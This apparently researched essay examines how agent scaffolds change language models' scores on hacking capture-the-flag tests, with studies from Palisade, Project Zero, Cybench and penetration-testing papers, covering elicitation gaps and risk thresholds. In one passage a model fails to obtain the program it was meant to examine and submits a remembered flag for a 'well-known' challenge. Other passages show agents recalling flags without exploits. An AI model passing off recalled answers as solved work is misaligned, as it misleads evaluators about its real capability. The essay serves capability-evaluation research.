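# Do Scaffolding Gains in AI Hacking Tests Shrink as Models Grow Stronger?

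## Scaffolds, hacking tests and the meaning of a near-ceiling score

AI developers and government institutes measure the hacking ability of language models by setting them security puzzles and counting the solutions. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to software, called a scaffold, that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Since 2024, several research groups have found that very simple scaffolds do about as well as elaborate ones, and some have found that the differences narrow with newer models. If that holds generally, a published score might be close to the most a model can do. But the scaffolds these groups compared may all have been weak.

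### Models, scaffolds and flags

An agent consists of a trained model, called the base model, and the software around it, called the scaffold or, in many papers, the "harness". ("Base model" can also mean a model that has not yet had instruction training.) The scaffold supplies the prompt, the tools, the memory and the control flow, meaning the rules for what happens next. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as this same pair and divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting the environment to the model, choosing the text the model receives at each step, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state and checking results. An engineer can change how the scaffold does any of these jobs without changing the model, so the same model can get quite different scores on the same test.

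The usual hacking test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF). Its designer builds a deliberately vulnerable system and hides a short string, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness should find it. The XBOW benchmark has 104 such tasks, each a small web application in its own container. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran agents on this benchmark. They planted a fresh random flag before every run, so that a memorised flag would be useless, and counted a task as solved only if the matching string appeared in the transcript. This scoring needs no judgement, but the tasks are somewhat unrealistic, since real targets have defenders who react and usually more than one machine.

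A cyber range is closer to a real network. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs several. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one whose nine flags are spread over a group of computers and together make up a single multi-step attack.

### One turn of the loop

The simplest scaffold in common use is the ReAct agent, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). At each step the model receives a context, the record of everything it has done and observed so far, and picks an action. *ReAct* added language, in the form of "thoughts", to the permitted actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context and shapes later steps.

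In an invented puzzle with no security content, a folder holds some text files and the model is told to find the hidden sentence. The model writes that it should look at what is there, and issues a command to list the folder. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the context, showing a note, a poem and a list of numbers. The model then prints the note, which reads "one word from each line". In its next thought, it writes that the numbers probably give the position of each word, so it prints the other two files and writes a short script to pick the words out. The result is gibberish, because the script counts from zero and the puzzle counts from one. The scaffold adds this output to the context too, and the model identifies the mistake in its next thought. The corrected script prints "the kettle is under the stairs", and the model submits the sentence for checking.

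The scaffold did very little here, but a more restrictive one would have made the same model fail. A limit of four commands would have ended the attempt when it reached the gibberish, and cutting every output after 200 characters would have removed most of the poem.

### What "scaffolding" bundles together

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and could not sort them into types. Their control flow ranges from fixed pipelines to tree search, and they have between zero and 37 tools. Eleven of the 13 combine several basic patterns, such as a ReAct loop inside a plan, or a loop with retries. "More scaffolding" can therefore mean adding to any of the parts below, which differ greatly in price.

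| Part | What it adds | Cost to build | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions, hints, worked examples | Hours | Almost nothing |
| Tools | Programs the model can call | Low for existing programs, high for purpose-built ones | Low |
| Planning step | A written plan before or during the task | A few lines of code | One or two extra model calls |
| Memory | Rules for keeping, summarising or dropping earlier text | Moderate | Can go up or down |
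| Several cooperating agents | Separate roles that pass work to each other | High | Multiplies with the number of agents |
| Number of attempts | Fresh starts on the same task | None | Rises in proportion |
| Token budget | More text, counted in tokens, within one attempt | None | Rises with the cap |

The number of attempts and the token budget are settings of the test rather than software, and some studies hold them fixed while others count them as part of the design. Increasing them takes money but no engineering. The size of a scaffold's code also doesn't predict how much it costs to run. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran several scaffolds with one model on the same 33 CTF tasks. A scaffold of 1,344 lines cost $1,279 to run, and one of several hundred thousand lines cost $727, partly because it had a spending cap.

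Studies of scaffolding disagree partly because they change different rows of this table. Dhakal and colleagues made four comparisons: they swapped one general coding agent for another, changed only the security advice in the prompt, compared a plain agent with published systems built for hacking, and changed the model while keeping the scaffold the same. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) compares five complete systems, which differ in nearly every part, and reports the best of three trials.

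Studies outside security can also accurately report either that scaffolding does not help or that it matters, depending on what they tried. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that three fuller coding scaffolds did not raise the single-attempt score of any of four models above what a minimal one achieved. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a study of general-assistant tasks, changed the control loop and found differences of up to 28 percentage points within one model. Its ReAct baseline also had a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, so even in this controlled study, the comparisons with ReAct varied both the control loop and the tools.

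### Scores as functions

A score can be written as S(m, s, b, T), where m is the base model, s the scaffold, b the budget (tokens per attempt and number of attempts) and T the set of tasks. This notation is adapted from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), which also includes the scorer, though that matters less when a flag either matches or does not. Their example shows how little a score can depend on the model. On a data-retrieval test whose scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission, two leading models scored 97.5 and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When Zhang and colleagues returned those decisions to the models and checked the answers against the truth, eight models that had looked alike ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim without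 its set-up is "just a claim about a testing configuration".

Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Testers usually estimate pass@k from more than k runs. Suppose an agent tries one task ten times and succeeds twice, so its estimated pass@1 on that task is 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. For n runs with c successes, the formula is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains why the shortcut of putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average (here it gives 67%). *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes independent runs, so it doesn't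 apply to an agent that carries notes from one attempt to the next.

Agents with equal pass@1 scores can behave very differently. If one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and another solves every task half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@5 of 50% and the second has a pass@5 of 97%.

### Scaffold gap and elicitation gap

The scaffold gap is the best scaffold's score minus the worst's, with the same model on the same tasks, which is how Starace computes it. This gap should be compared with how much scores vary by chance between runs of the same scaffold. Pi, one of the general coding agents that Dhakal and colleagues ran, solved 58 of the 104 XBOW tasks on its first pass and 46 on its second, with the same model and settings. If those two passes had come from two identical scaffolds, they would have shown a gap of 12 tasks.

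Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds and teams of agents among the techniques, and cites research in which the gains matched a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Further training of the model also counts as elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a reported score and the best score the same model could reach with a stated amount of further effort. The definition must specify the effort because a week of work by one engineer and a year of work by a state agency would give different gaps.

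If a tester published only the score from the worst scaffold tried, the elicitation gap was at least as large as the scaffold gap, because the best scaffold's score was also reachable. In Starace's largest result, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder tasks with the ReAct agent and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, after the removal of runs spoiled by a provider's software fault. Anyone who had published the 56% would have understated what the model could do by at least 28 points. A small scaffold gap doesn't show that the elicitation gap is small, because an untried scaffold could score higher than the best one tried.

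Invented numbers make this plain. Two models, A and B, each attempt the same 100 tasks:

| Scaffold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 41 | 41 |
| ReAct agent with a planning step | 43 | 43 |
| Three cooperating agents | 42 | 42 |
| General coding agent | 44 | 44 |
| Best an expert team could build in three months (nobody has run it) | 46 | 71 |
| Scaffold gap among the four tried | 3 | 3 |
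| Elicitation gap from a published 44 | 2 | 27 |

The published data for A and B are identical. Model B's position could easily arise if all four scaffolds shared a weakness, such as the same low token cap or the same missing program, and so failed on the same tasks. Data from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who work at a company that sells security agents, show a milder case. The two best scaffolds each solved 15 of 33 tasks. Four scaffolds running separately solved 17 between them, and four that shared their findings solved 19. Some of that gain comes from making four attempts instead of one, but the model was the same throughout, so 15 was not its limit.

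### Three claims that need different evidence

People discussing these results tend to conflate three claims. The first is that simple scaffolds match elaborate ones on a given test. The second is that score differences between scaffolds shrink as models improve. The third, the near-ceiling reading, is that a published score is close to the highest the model could achieve.

To show that a simple scaffold matches an elaborate one, an experimenter needs the same model, tasks and budget on both sides, enough repeated runs to rule out a meaningful difference, and an elaborate scaffold that has been competently built and debugged. Dhakal and colleagues argue that builders of elaborate systems should have to beat a strong plain agent under those conditions before crediting the architecture. That seems right for judging architectures, but the comparison is less informative about models, because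 a badly designed elaborate scaffold will also lose to a plain one. A match on one test with one model is also not evidence of a trend, since the gap may have been just as small two years earlier or may widen on harder tasks.

To show that scaffolding gaps shrink as models improve, researchers need to test older and newer models with the same scaffolds. They also need a test on which even the newer models score well below 100%. A test is saturated when scores are so near 100% that it can no longer separate models or scaffolds. Saturation shrinks gaps even when a scaffold is as useful as before. For example, a scaffold that halves the failure rate lifts an older model by 25 points, from 50% to 75%, but a newer one by only 2, from 96% to 98%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-strength model for this reason, expecting a leading one to saturate the easier tasks and compress the differences.

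Scaffolding gains can also look smaller on new models because engineers have had less time to fit their scaffolds to them. When the scores of simple and elaborate scaffolds converged on a software-engineering test, UK AISI named both saturation and this lag as possible explanations. Starace preregistered a prediction that more capable models would show smaller gaps, but it failed on the harder tasks.

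Even if gaps between scaffolds shrink on a test with plenty of room for higher scores, that would not show that a model's published score is near the best it can do. A scaffold nobody has built may outperform all those compared, by a margin that grows as models get stronger. For example, a stronger model might get more out of a good debugger than a weak model could. Evidence that a score is near the model's limit has to come from attempts to beat it. A separate team would spend a stated amount of time and money on tools, budgets and perhaps training for the same model, and fail to raise the score much. A score near the test's maximum is not enough. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that a simple agent solved 95% of a high-school-level test, yet concludes that models' hacking abilities remained under-elicited.

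The difference matters because developers and governments compare such scores with risk thresholds. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 60 of the 100 invented tasks. Model B, with its published score of 44, would be released without them, although a patient attacker could get it to solve 71. Testers often describe their results as lower bounds. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its results as reasonable lower bounds, according to Starace, and UK AISI says that it may be underestimating the ceiling. A reader who mistakes a lower bound for a ceiling will underestimate the risk, by an amount that cannot be worked out from the scaffold gap.

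## A simple agent on a high-school hacking test

The 95% score comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Turtayev and colleagues there spent some weeks in 2024 changing an agent and rerunning it on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students. They published the results that December. Three other groups had already published results on these puzzles, and the highest score was 72%.

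### The scores to beat

InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks, all from picoCTF, a practice site for students. They run on InterCode, a general set-up for coding agents that runs the model's commands inside a container (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, *InterCode*, 2023). The tasks are easy by human standards. The people who compiled them needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve one, according to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), but GPT-4 solved only 40 in the original tests. *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023), which introduced the test, concluded that language agents had some rudimentary security knowledge but could not carry out multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box".

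In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported a lower score for its Gemini 1.0 model, which solved 24 of 81 tasks (29%). DeepMind had dropped some tasks from the set.

The 72% score came from EnIGMA, an agent that Abramovich and colleagues built for security work and published in September 2024. An ordinary agent must wait for each command to finish, so it cannot easily use a program that stays open and waits for more input. EnIGMA had "interactive agent tools" for this purpose. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), who rebuilt the agent for *Cyber-Zero*, list its components: commands to start a debugger and step through a program, commands to hold open a connection to a remote server, tools for turning compiled programs back into readable code, and a language model that summarised long outputs. Each task had a budget of $3.

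### From 26 tasks to 81

Turtayev and colleagues first removed 15 tasks they considered unsolvable, leaving 85. Twelve of the removed tasks needed internet resources that had disappeared, two needed a model that could process images, and one had an answer that no longer matched its website.

Their baseline copied InterCode's "Try Again" loop, which continues until the model succeeds or runs out of turns, and allowed ten actions per task. The model saw only the last five commands and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters. GPT-4o solved 26 tasks this way, GPT-4 solved 40, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 49. Since GPT-4 beat the newer GPT-4o, the score may have depended partly on something other than hacking ability, such as how reliably each model produced valid commands.

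The same agent often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. The researchers therefore gave it ten attempts, wiping the container and the agent's memory in between. The number of tasks solved rose from 26 to 43 with GPT-4o and from 40 to 53 with GPT-4.

They then read the logs and fixed what was going wrong:

- The agent now received its full history, with each output cut at 3,500 characters instead of 500.
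- It got 12 turns instead of ten, because it had often found the flag and then run out of turns before submitting it.
- OpenAI's "structured output" feature, which forces replies into a fixed format, helped GPT-4o to write valid commands and submit flags correctly.
- The container now ran Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and included programs that the model had tried to call and found missing.

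They added nothing like EnIGMA's interactive tools, and even banned text editors to keep the agent simple.

After these repairs, they compared ways of organising the agent's reasoning. In Plan&Solve, the scaffold lists the files, the model writes a plan and carries it out, and it plans again before the sixth turn. Plan&Solve beat the baseline but not ReAct, in which the model repeats a loop of thought, action and observation. The first ReAct version, with GPT-4o and ten turns, solved 83% of the tasks. The final version, ReAct&Plan, had 30 turns and added a single planning step before the twelfth. In this version, o1-preview wrote the plan and GPT-4o did everything else. With five attempts per task, it solved 81 of the 85 tasks (95%).

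The researchers tried Tree of Thoughts on the four remaining tasks. In this method, the model proposes five possible actions at each step. The scaffold tries each one in a fresh copy of the environment, after replaying all the earlier commands, and an evaluator keeps the two most promising branches. This was by far the most elaborate design in the study, but it did no better than ReAct&Plan, and running ReAct several times worked better.

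| Agent | Model | Attempts | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step baseline | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| 10-step baseline | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| 10-step baseline | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| 10-step baseline | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| 10-step baseline | GPT-4 | 10 | 53 |
| ReAct, 30 turns | GPT-4o | 5 | 78 |
| ReAct&Plan | GPT-4o, also for the plan | 5 | 79 |
| ReAct&Plan | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for the plan | 5 | 81 |

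The cleanest comparison in this table uses GPT-4o in both setups. It solved 43 tasks with the baseline and ten attempts, and 79 with ReAct&Plan and five attempts. The gain of 36 tasks, or 42 percentage points, must come from the scaffold, since the model was the same and had fewer attempts.

### What each part contributed

To find out which changes mattered, Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation, altering one thing in the final agent at a time.

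| Change to the final agent | Solved, of 85 | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o planned instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No extra programs installed | 78 | 3 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No structured output | 73 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 |

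Most of these losses are too small to distinguish from chance. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its count is √(np(1 − p)), which is about 2.0 tasks for 81 of 85 and 2.5 for 78 of 85. The standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.5²), or 3.2 tasks, so a loss of three tasks is roughly one standard error. This calculation is crude because it treats the two results as independent, although both agents faced the same puzzles. But even if the altered agent failed three tasks that the original solved and gained none, the difference could easily be chance. If each of those three tasks were equally likely to favor either agent, all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time.

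Only the last two rows exceed two standard errors. One is a weaker model, which isn't a scaffold change, and the other is the fixed reply format. Much of the benefit of scaffolding for GPT-4o here seems to have come from preventing garbled commands.

The ablation also understates how much the parts contribute. Removing any one lowers the score by at most eight tasks, yet together they added 36, probably because one part can compensate for the loss of another. For example, an agent that wastes a turn on a missing program can recover if it has 30 turns and five attempts. Turtayev and colleagues also never removed the thoughts or the full history from the final agent. They call ReAct their most significant improvement, and the order in which the scores rose supports this, but no controlled test in the study isolates its effect.

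### Was the simple agent better than EnIGMA?

Turtayev and colleagues write that they beat EnIGMA with a simpler implementation, 95% to 72%. Much of that 23-point lead comes from differences unrelated to either scaffold.

The two percentages cover different sets of tasks. If all 15 excluded tasks count as failures for the Palisade agent, it solved 81 of 100. Alternatively, one can assume that EnIGMA also failed all 15, which gives it 72 of 85. The lead is nine tasks either way. (It would be larger if EnIGMA solved some of the 15.)

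Palisade's agent had five attempts per task, and EnIGMA apparently had one. On the baseline, ten attempts had let GPT-4 solve 13 more tasks and GPT-4o 17 more, so even half of that effect would account for most of the nine tasks. The models also differed. OpenAI released o1-preview in the same month that the EnIGMA paper appeared, so Abramovich and colleagues are very unlikely to have used it for their results.

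The first ReAct version is a fairer comparison for EnIGMA because it used GPT-4o alone and, it seems, a single attempt. It solved 83% of the tasks, or about 71, while EnIGMA solved 72.

Later results with EnIGMA point the same way. Zhuo and colleagues made a revised version, EnIGMA+, which limits the agent to 40 turns instead of a $3 budget and handles long outputs more simply. They could not set up nine of the tasks, so they ran the other 91. Their paper, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 78 of them (85.7%) on a single-attempt basis. Palisade's agent solved 81 tasks in five attempts.

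The evidence suggests that a plain agent did about as well as an elaborate one on easy puzzles. This doesn't show that the elaborate agent's interactive tools are useless, because nobody in the study tested the ReAct agent with those tools added. It also doesn't show whether a plain agent would do as well on hard puzzles. On the NYU CTF Bench, a set of university-level tasks, EnIGMA solved 13.5% and D-CIPHER, a system of three cooperating agents, solved 19.0%. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) credits the difference to the way D-CIPHER divides the work, although neither system is a plain agent.

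### Had the models seen the answers?

The picoCTF puzzles and many of their solutions are public. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious of their own results, partly because the results were much better than earlier ones. An agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo had also sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks.

The researchers tested for this by telling an agent to submit flags without solving anything, with 12 turns per task. It got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which the researchers took as a sign that the tasks were straightforward, and the other two took longer. Two of the seven are the same puzzle, which appears twice in the set. The researchers also describe a normal run in which the agent, while working on one task, used a web address from a different task that it had not been shown. They concluded that GPT's training data probably included part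 of the test, and that this might explain why GPT models started from higher scores than Gemini.

Nine known flags cannot account for the 95%. If the final agent solved all nine, removing them leaves 72 of 76 tasks, which is still 95%. The baseline used the same GPT-4o, so it would also have had access to any memorised flags, but it solved only 26 tasks. However, this check would not detect whether a model had read how to solve a puzzle without remembering the flag itself. Such knowledge is useful only once the scaffold lets the model run the right commands and read the full output, so some of the 36-task gain could come from it.

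### Cheap changes and low published scores

The study is good evidence that elaborate tools were unnecessary on this test. By the end of 2024, a small team had scored more than three times DeepMind's 29%, mostly with changes that take hours to make. This is also evidence against the reading that 29% was near the ceiling for language models in early 2024. Some of the improvement came from the models, though how much is unknown because nobody reran Gemini 1.0 with the new scaffold. But GPT-4o alone went from 26 tasks to 79 with a better scaffold and five attempts.

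Turtayev and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves. They called the models under-elicited and wrote that earlier studies had not brought out everything models could do, and that risky capabilities needed stronger evaluations. They took the steady rise in their own scores as a sign that these abilities had been "readily accessible".

A defender of the near-ceiling reading could argue that the baseline was unfair because it hid most of the history and cut off the outputs, so the early gains came from removing handicaps. Once the agent had a full record, working tools and a reliable reply format, planning added perhaps three tasks and Tree of Thoughts added none. On this view, a competent plain agent gets close to a model's limit, and only badly handicapped agents fall far short. This may be right, but the InterCode-CTF results can't show whether it is, because the final agent had only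 four tasks left to solve and no scaffold could have gained more than that. People who publish a score also don't always know that their scaffold is holding the model back. The ten-turn limit and the 500-character cut were InterCode-style settings that looked reasonable, and the problem was noticed only when someone read the logs.

### Project Naptime and the Cybench scaffolds

Six months before the Palisade study, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, made a similar point about a different test, Meta's CyberSecEval 2. That test gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would make the program misbehave. The model had to answer at once, in a fixed format, without any written reasoning. Meta's researchers concluded from the low scores that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand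 thought these restrictions made the tasks unrealistically difficult, since vulnerability research normally means forming a hypothesis, testing it and trying again. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, and it automatically checked whether an answer worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

On the buffer-overflow tests, where scores run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's paper. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten. Extra attempts explain little of this, since 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt reached only 0.20. The other headline result, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory-corruption tests, is less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo started at 0.16, not 0.24, and reached 0.76 with 20 attempts. Some of the tests also had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed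 it, Naptime scored 0.55 in 20 attempts, compared with 0.32 for a single-prompt approach given as many attempts.

Naptime barely helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.04 on the buffer-overflow tests in one attempt and 0.21 in 20, about the same as without the tools. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complex environment, because it has to chain several tool calls together correctly. If so, a scaffold can help more as models improve, at least up to a point. Very small changes to the prompt mattered too. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score in 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence telling it to look for a vulnerability.

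The *Cybench* paper, from Stanford University, found much smaller differences. Zhang, Perry and colleagues ran two models on 40 tasks from professional competitions, using four scaffolds. The standard scaffold prompted the model to reflect, plan and keep a log before each command. Of the other three, one removed everything except the command, one provided a terminal that stayed open between turns, and one added web search. Each model had three attempts at a task, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

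| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Commands only | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Open terminal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 15.0% |

Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the scaffold gap is two tasks for Claude and three for GPT-4o. A single score of 17.5% has a standard error of about 2.4 tasks. The paper says that the effects of scaffolding depend on the model, and one reason appears in its logs. Commands in the open terminal had to end with a newline character, which Claude supplied consistently and GPT-4o often omitted. In one run, GPT-4o spent eight turns sending commands that did not execute before it got the format right.

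These small gaps are weak evidence that scaffolds don't matter. Neither model, with any scaffold, solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, so most of the test was too hard to show a difference. All four scaffolds were also limited to 15 turns and 6,000 tokens of input, which is very little for a professional-level puzzle and is the kind of shared limit that makes several scaffolds fail together. The differences grew when the researchers split each task into guided steps, with Claude completing 27.5% of tasks with the open terminal and 17.5% with the standard scaffold. Later models score far higher on Cybench.

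### InterCode-CTF after 2024

Turtayev and colleagues declared InterCode-CTF saturated and told other researchers to move to harder tests. This was sound advice for judging the strongest models. With EnIGMA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 86% of InterCode-CTF but only 17% of the NYU tasks, so a near-perfect score on a high-school test left much of a model's hacking ability unmeasured.

Researchers still use the test for other purposes. Some have used it to study how far an agent can improve its own prompts. Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 486 successful runs from other hacking puzzles, and its score on the test rose from 65.9% to 83.5% with the same scaffold. In September 2026, *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* applied the test to language models small enough to run on a local machine, because the puzzles are still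 difficult for them.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six strong models on InterCode-CTF, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. Each model ran in the D-CIPHER scaffold and had one attempt per task, with a $3 limit. The median model recovered 79% of the flags, less than Palisade's agent had managed in 2024 with far weaker models. The single attempt and the budget probably explain some of the shortfall. Palisade had excluded tasks that depend on defunct websites, which may explain some of it too.

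Milner and colleagues also traced how the agents got each flag. In the median case, only 64% of the recovered flags followed a demonstrated exploit. Some of the rest were legitimate, because a model can sometimes solve a puzzle this easy by reasoning alone or find the flag in plain view. But in one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro never managed to download the program it was supposed to examine, despite repeated attempts. It called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway.

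## The same agent systems run on older and newer models

Palisade's agent and the Cybench scaffolds ran on models from roughly one generation. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, published by Gelei Deng and colleagues in February 2026, tested the same scaffolds on older and newer models. (Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.) The paper offers the most direct evidence from computer security that scaffold gaps shrink. It reports that "performance gaps across solutions compress by over half" when GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o. But Deng and colleagues also built a new system, PentestGPT v2, which beats the older ones by about 30 percentage points on a newer model.

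### Five systems, four models, three tests

Deng and colleagues found 28 penetration-testing systems from 2023 to 2025. Ten met their criteria, and they ran five of those:

- **PentestGPT** keeps a tree of tasks and summarises long outputs. Deng also led the team that built it. In the original version, as *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) points out, a human operator ran the commands and could correct mistakes in them. Deng and colleagues do not explain who played that part here.
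- **AutoPT** is a single agent that moves through a fixed set of states.
- **PentestAgent** uses several agents and retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and adding the results to the prompt.
- **VulnBot** gives several agents separate roles in three phases: gathering information, scanning and exploitation.
- **Cochise** specialises in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on company networks, although *Cochise* (2026) describes a thin harness that only runs commands and returns their output.

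The shortest tasks came from the XBOW benchmark and usually take one to three steps. The PentestGPT Benchmark has 13 vulnerable machines from two practice sites, and an agent must gain full control of a machine to score. GOAD is a simulated Windows network of five computers, where an attack typically takes five to ten linked steps.

Each system ran with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Deng and colleagues included GPT-4o because most of the systems had been tuned for models of its generation. They report the best of three trials, which seems to mean the score from the best complete pass, not the number of tasks solved in at least one of the three.

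| System | XBOW, GPT-4o | XBOW, GPT-5 | Machines (of 13), GPT-4o | Machines, GPT-5 | GOAD hosts (of 5), GPT-4o | GOAD hosts, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

With the other two models, the XBOW scores ran from 35% to 44% (Gemini) and from 37% to 46% (Claude).

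### Scaffolding as a workaround

Deng and colleagues attribute the narrowing to newer models doing unaided what each scaffold component was built to help with. PentestGPT summarised its outputs because early models could take in little text at once, but some newer models accept a million tokens. Splitting the work between agents helped models that lost track of long instructions, which newer models follow much better. Retrieval made up for poor knowledge of security tools, but newer models have learned more about those tools in training.

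They expect other difficulties to remain: planning over ten or more steps, choosing between exploring and attacking, remembering facts as the context fills up, and judging how hard a path will be. These difficulties come from the structure of the task, so they require a scaffold that adds something the model lacks.

The argument is plausible, but the five-system comparison tests it only indirectly, because nobody removed the summariser or the retrieval system and measured how much the scores fell on an old model and a new one. The changes in score give mixed support. VulnBot, which divides work among separate roles, led on GPT-4o but gained only 6 points from GPT-5, while PentestGPT gained 15. But PentestAgent also gained 15 and finished first, and it combines role-splitting with retrieval, two of the supposed workarounds.

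In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on retrieval. They removed the knowledge base from six systems, all running on the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. Each system attempted 22 XBOW tasks twice, with harder tasks worth more points and a maximum score of 130. Four systems scored higher without the knowledge base, including one that rose from 42 to 57. The other two lost 4 and 6 points. In the logs, agents rarely searched the knowledge base, and the results often sent them after the wrong weakness. In the system that improved most, a list of sample passwords had kept the agent from finding the right one.

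Retrieval, at least as these developers built it, helps a recent model little. Peng and colleagues did not test an older model, so they cannot show that retrieval helped earlier ones.

### How much the gap shrank

The XBOW scores ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues divide the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the lowest score, which gives 44% (12/27) for GPT-4o and 22.5% (9/40) for GPT-5, a fall of about half. In percentage points, the gap shrank by only a quarter, from 12 to 9.

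Much of the fall in the relative spread comes from a rise in its denominator, the worst system's success rate. If every system had gained 13 points, the gap would have stayed at 12 points, but the relative spread would still have dropped from 44% to 30%. The relative spread falls only slightly when it is calculated from failures instead of successes. With GPT-4o, the worst system failed 73% of the tasks and the best failed 61%, so the worst had 20% more failures. With GPT-5, it had 18% more.

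The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting failures instead of successes only inverts it. The odds of success are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed. For GPT-4o, the best system's odds were 39/61 and the worst's were 27/73, a ratio of 1.73, where 1 would mean no difference. For GPT-5, the ratio is 1.44. On this scale the gap shrank, but by less than the headline suggests.

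The lower two rows of the next table come from a later experiment in the same paper, which left out Cochise. Cochise was neither best nor worst on XBOW, so the ranges in the upper rows would be the same without it.

| Model | Lowest and highest XBOW score | Gap in points | Gap relative to lowest score | Odds ratio | Extra failures of the worst system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27–39% | 12 | 44% | 1.73 | 20% |
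| GPT-5 | 40–49% | 9 | 22.5% | 1.44 | 18% |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 50–61% | 11 | 22% | 1.56 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | 51–60% | 9 | 18% | 1.44 | 22.5% |

The best scale depends on the question. Comparing a score with a risk threshold requires points, because the threshold is a number of solved tasks. The odds ratio is more useful for judging whether a scaffold's effect changed as all the scores rose. The relative spread is a poor guide to trends because it tends to fall whenever scores rise.

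The gap does not narrow steadily on any of these scales. The later experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning, and the gap among the four older systems stayed between 8 and 11 points in every case. If the gap really shrank, it did so between GPT-4o and GPT-5, with no further drop after that.

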